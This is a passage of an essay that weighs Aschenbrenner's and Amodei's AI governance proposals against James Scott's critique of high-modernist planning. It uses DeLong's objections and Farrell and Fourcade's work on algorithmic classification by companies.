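Aschenbrenner also lacks the high modernist's confidence in planners. He says he has no illusions about government and would almost never recommend its heavy involvement in an industry. During the most dangerous year, he expects a "fog of war" in which neither problems nor solutions are clear in advance, and he admits that perhaps nobody is up to the task. High modernists also dismissed inherited institutions, whereas he trusts the constitution because it is old. He is as certain about where AI is going as Scott's planners were about the future,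 but less sure than they were that anyone will manage it well.

Amodei is even more cautious about regulation. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic choices. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He wants people to try AI in as many ways as possible so that society discovers new kinds of work. He says policy cannot directly address how people will find meaning and leaves that question to society as a whole, whereas a high modernist would have planned for it.

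He does not apply the same caution to geopolitics. If regulators know too little to write detailed rules for one industry, officials probably also know too little to predict how dozens of countries will respond to a coalition that makes life outside it steadily less attractive. He answers that the coalition would grow gradually and its members would remain sovereign, so it could learn as it went.

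That is a good safeguard, but the coalition can still be high-modernist. Scott's list of leading high modernists includes Jean Monnet, the French official who inspired the European Coal and Steel Community. Six democracies founded it in 1951 to pool control of two industries needed for war. The European Union, which grew out of it, added members gradually and with their consent. Monnet's case suggests that a high-modernist plan can turn out well when states are free to refuse it. Amodei's coalition would leave its members that freedom, but it would deliberately make refusing harder.

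### Defence or a better world

Supporters can also argue that defending a country is different from trying to perfect it. Scott conceded that a war may leave no alternative to planning. But he said such plans assume heroic certainty about the future and about how to achieve the goal, and that governments often had to change or abandon them.

A defensive plan can also extend beyond defense. Rathenau organized raw materials for a war and ended up designing a peacetime society. Aschenbrenner already describes a "post-superintelligence world order" under American leadership after the emergency, though he says little about what life in it would be like.

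Most of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that powerful AI could do, and the coalition takes up only a small part. He thought AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, prevent or cure most diseases, and help poor countries grow far faster. He also suggested that AI finance ministers and central bankers might help developing countries match the fastest growth that East Asia had achieved. Using AI to steer a poor country's development is closer to the schemes in Scott's book than anything in Aschenbrenner's project is.

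The essay therefore goes well beyond defence, but its ambition alone does not make it high-modernist. Amodei asked how governments could adopt such systems while keeping their right to decide for themselves, and he criticized people in AI who see themselves as prophets leading everyone to salvation. He did not propose forcing a cure or an economic policy on anyone. Scott admitted that his portrait of high modernists was in one respect "grossly unfair", because doctors and public-health engineers who could have saved millions of lives often had to fight prejudice and vested interests.

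The difficulty comes from combining the two parts. The coalition would offer AI's benefits in return for support, so a programme to cure disease would also help build an international order, unless Amodei's plan provided lifesaving benefits regardless of membership.

### Problems with Scott's argument

The economist Brad DeLong raised objections that affect how far anyone should rely on Scott here. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), DeLong asks why Scott opened with German foresters whose planted forests eventually sickened, rather than with English farmers of about a century earlier, who used systematic experiments to find better ways to rotate crops and feed the soil. Readers can learn from a book about failures how schemes fail, but not how often they do.

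The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Scott cut from his book, is another possible counterexample. Under David Lilienthal, it built a dozen dams and brought electricity to seven states. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* notes that it finished most of the dams during the shortages of the Second World War. The reservoirs also forced thousands of families from their homes, and those families might not have called the project a success.

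The Manhattan Project succeeded as well, and its success helps show where Scott's criticism applies. Groves had a definite object to build and a clear test of whether it worked. Training a powerful model is partly such a task, and Scott gives little reason to think a government would fail at it. He gives much better reasons to doubt that officials could design a lasting world order around the model, because that order would depend on the habits and reactions of billions of people.

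DeLong also objects that Scott repeated Hayek's case against central planning without properly acknowledging it. Hayek had argued decades earlier that planners could never gather the practical knowledge spread among millions of people, and that markets make better use of it. Scott insisted that large markets also destroy such knowledge. DeLong calls this claim "undemonstrated" at best. He sees practical skill everywhere in modern capitalism, from supermarket checkouts to flight simulators. He argues that companies that try to turn workers into machines usually fail and lose their business to competitors that value their workers' skills.

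Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, defends Scott. He wishes Scott had explained his disagreement with Hayek more fully, but thinks the reasons are in the book and are partly compelling.

If DeLong is right, Scott's argument counts more heavily against a national project than against competing labs. A private lab that ignored its researchers' practical knowledge would fall behind, and a rival could hire those researchers. A merged project would have no American rival to push it to correct its mistakes. The coalition is in between because it would keep the labs separate but give them similar rules.

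Superintelligence might also weaken Scott's explanation that plans fail because planners work from maps and statistics that leave out most of what people know. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including much that nobody ever put into rules. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell calls it an open question whether machine learning can capture some of this knowledge better than older methods did. If it can, a planner with superintelligence might avoid some of the mistakes that ruined earlier schemes. But people might still not want what the planner chose for them, and a planner who made fewer mistakes might see less reason to ask them.

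### Companies as high modernists

Keeping AI in private hands would not necessarily avoid the charge of high modernism. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) argues that companies now use algorithms to classify and control people much as Scott's bureaucracies did. Farrell and Fourcade call this "high-tech modernism" and think it also resembles a market, because the algorithms keep adjusting to what people do.

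American lending shows how this kind of classification differs from the older kind. Lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see it and organize against it. After the law banned this, lenders turned to individual credit scores, which were harder to contest. Some later systems used signals as faint as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. People cannot argue with a category they do not know about, and Farrell and Fourcade think this takes away one of the main ways people used to push back against bureaucracies.

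Scott's planners openly claimed to know better than the public, while technology companies say they only give people what they want. Farrell and Fourcade reply that someone still chooses the algorithms' goals. A social media company sets its algorithm to keep people scrolling, and an online shop sets its algorithm to make them buy.

Their examples come from lending, search and social media, so applying them to frontier AI labs is an extrapolation. But labs also make choices that their users cannot see, such as what a model refuses to do and which answers it learns to prefer. The labs do not have the backing of the authoritarian state that Scott describes. A customer who dislikes one model can also usually try another, which limits the harm as long as several good models exist.

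A national project would remove this protection if it merged the labs and then used their models to run public services. Officials could sort people into categories hidden from outsiders, as companies already do, and could enforce those categories with taxes, police and borders. Amodei's idea that people in a dispute with the government should have AI as good as the government's partly answers this danger. But people would first have to find out that the government had classified them.
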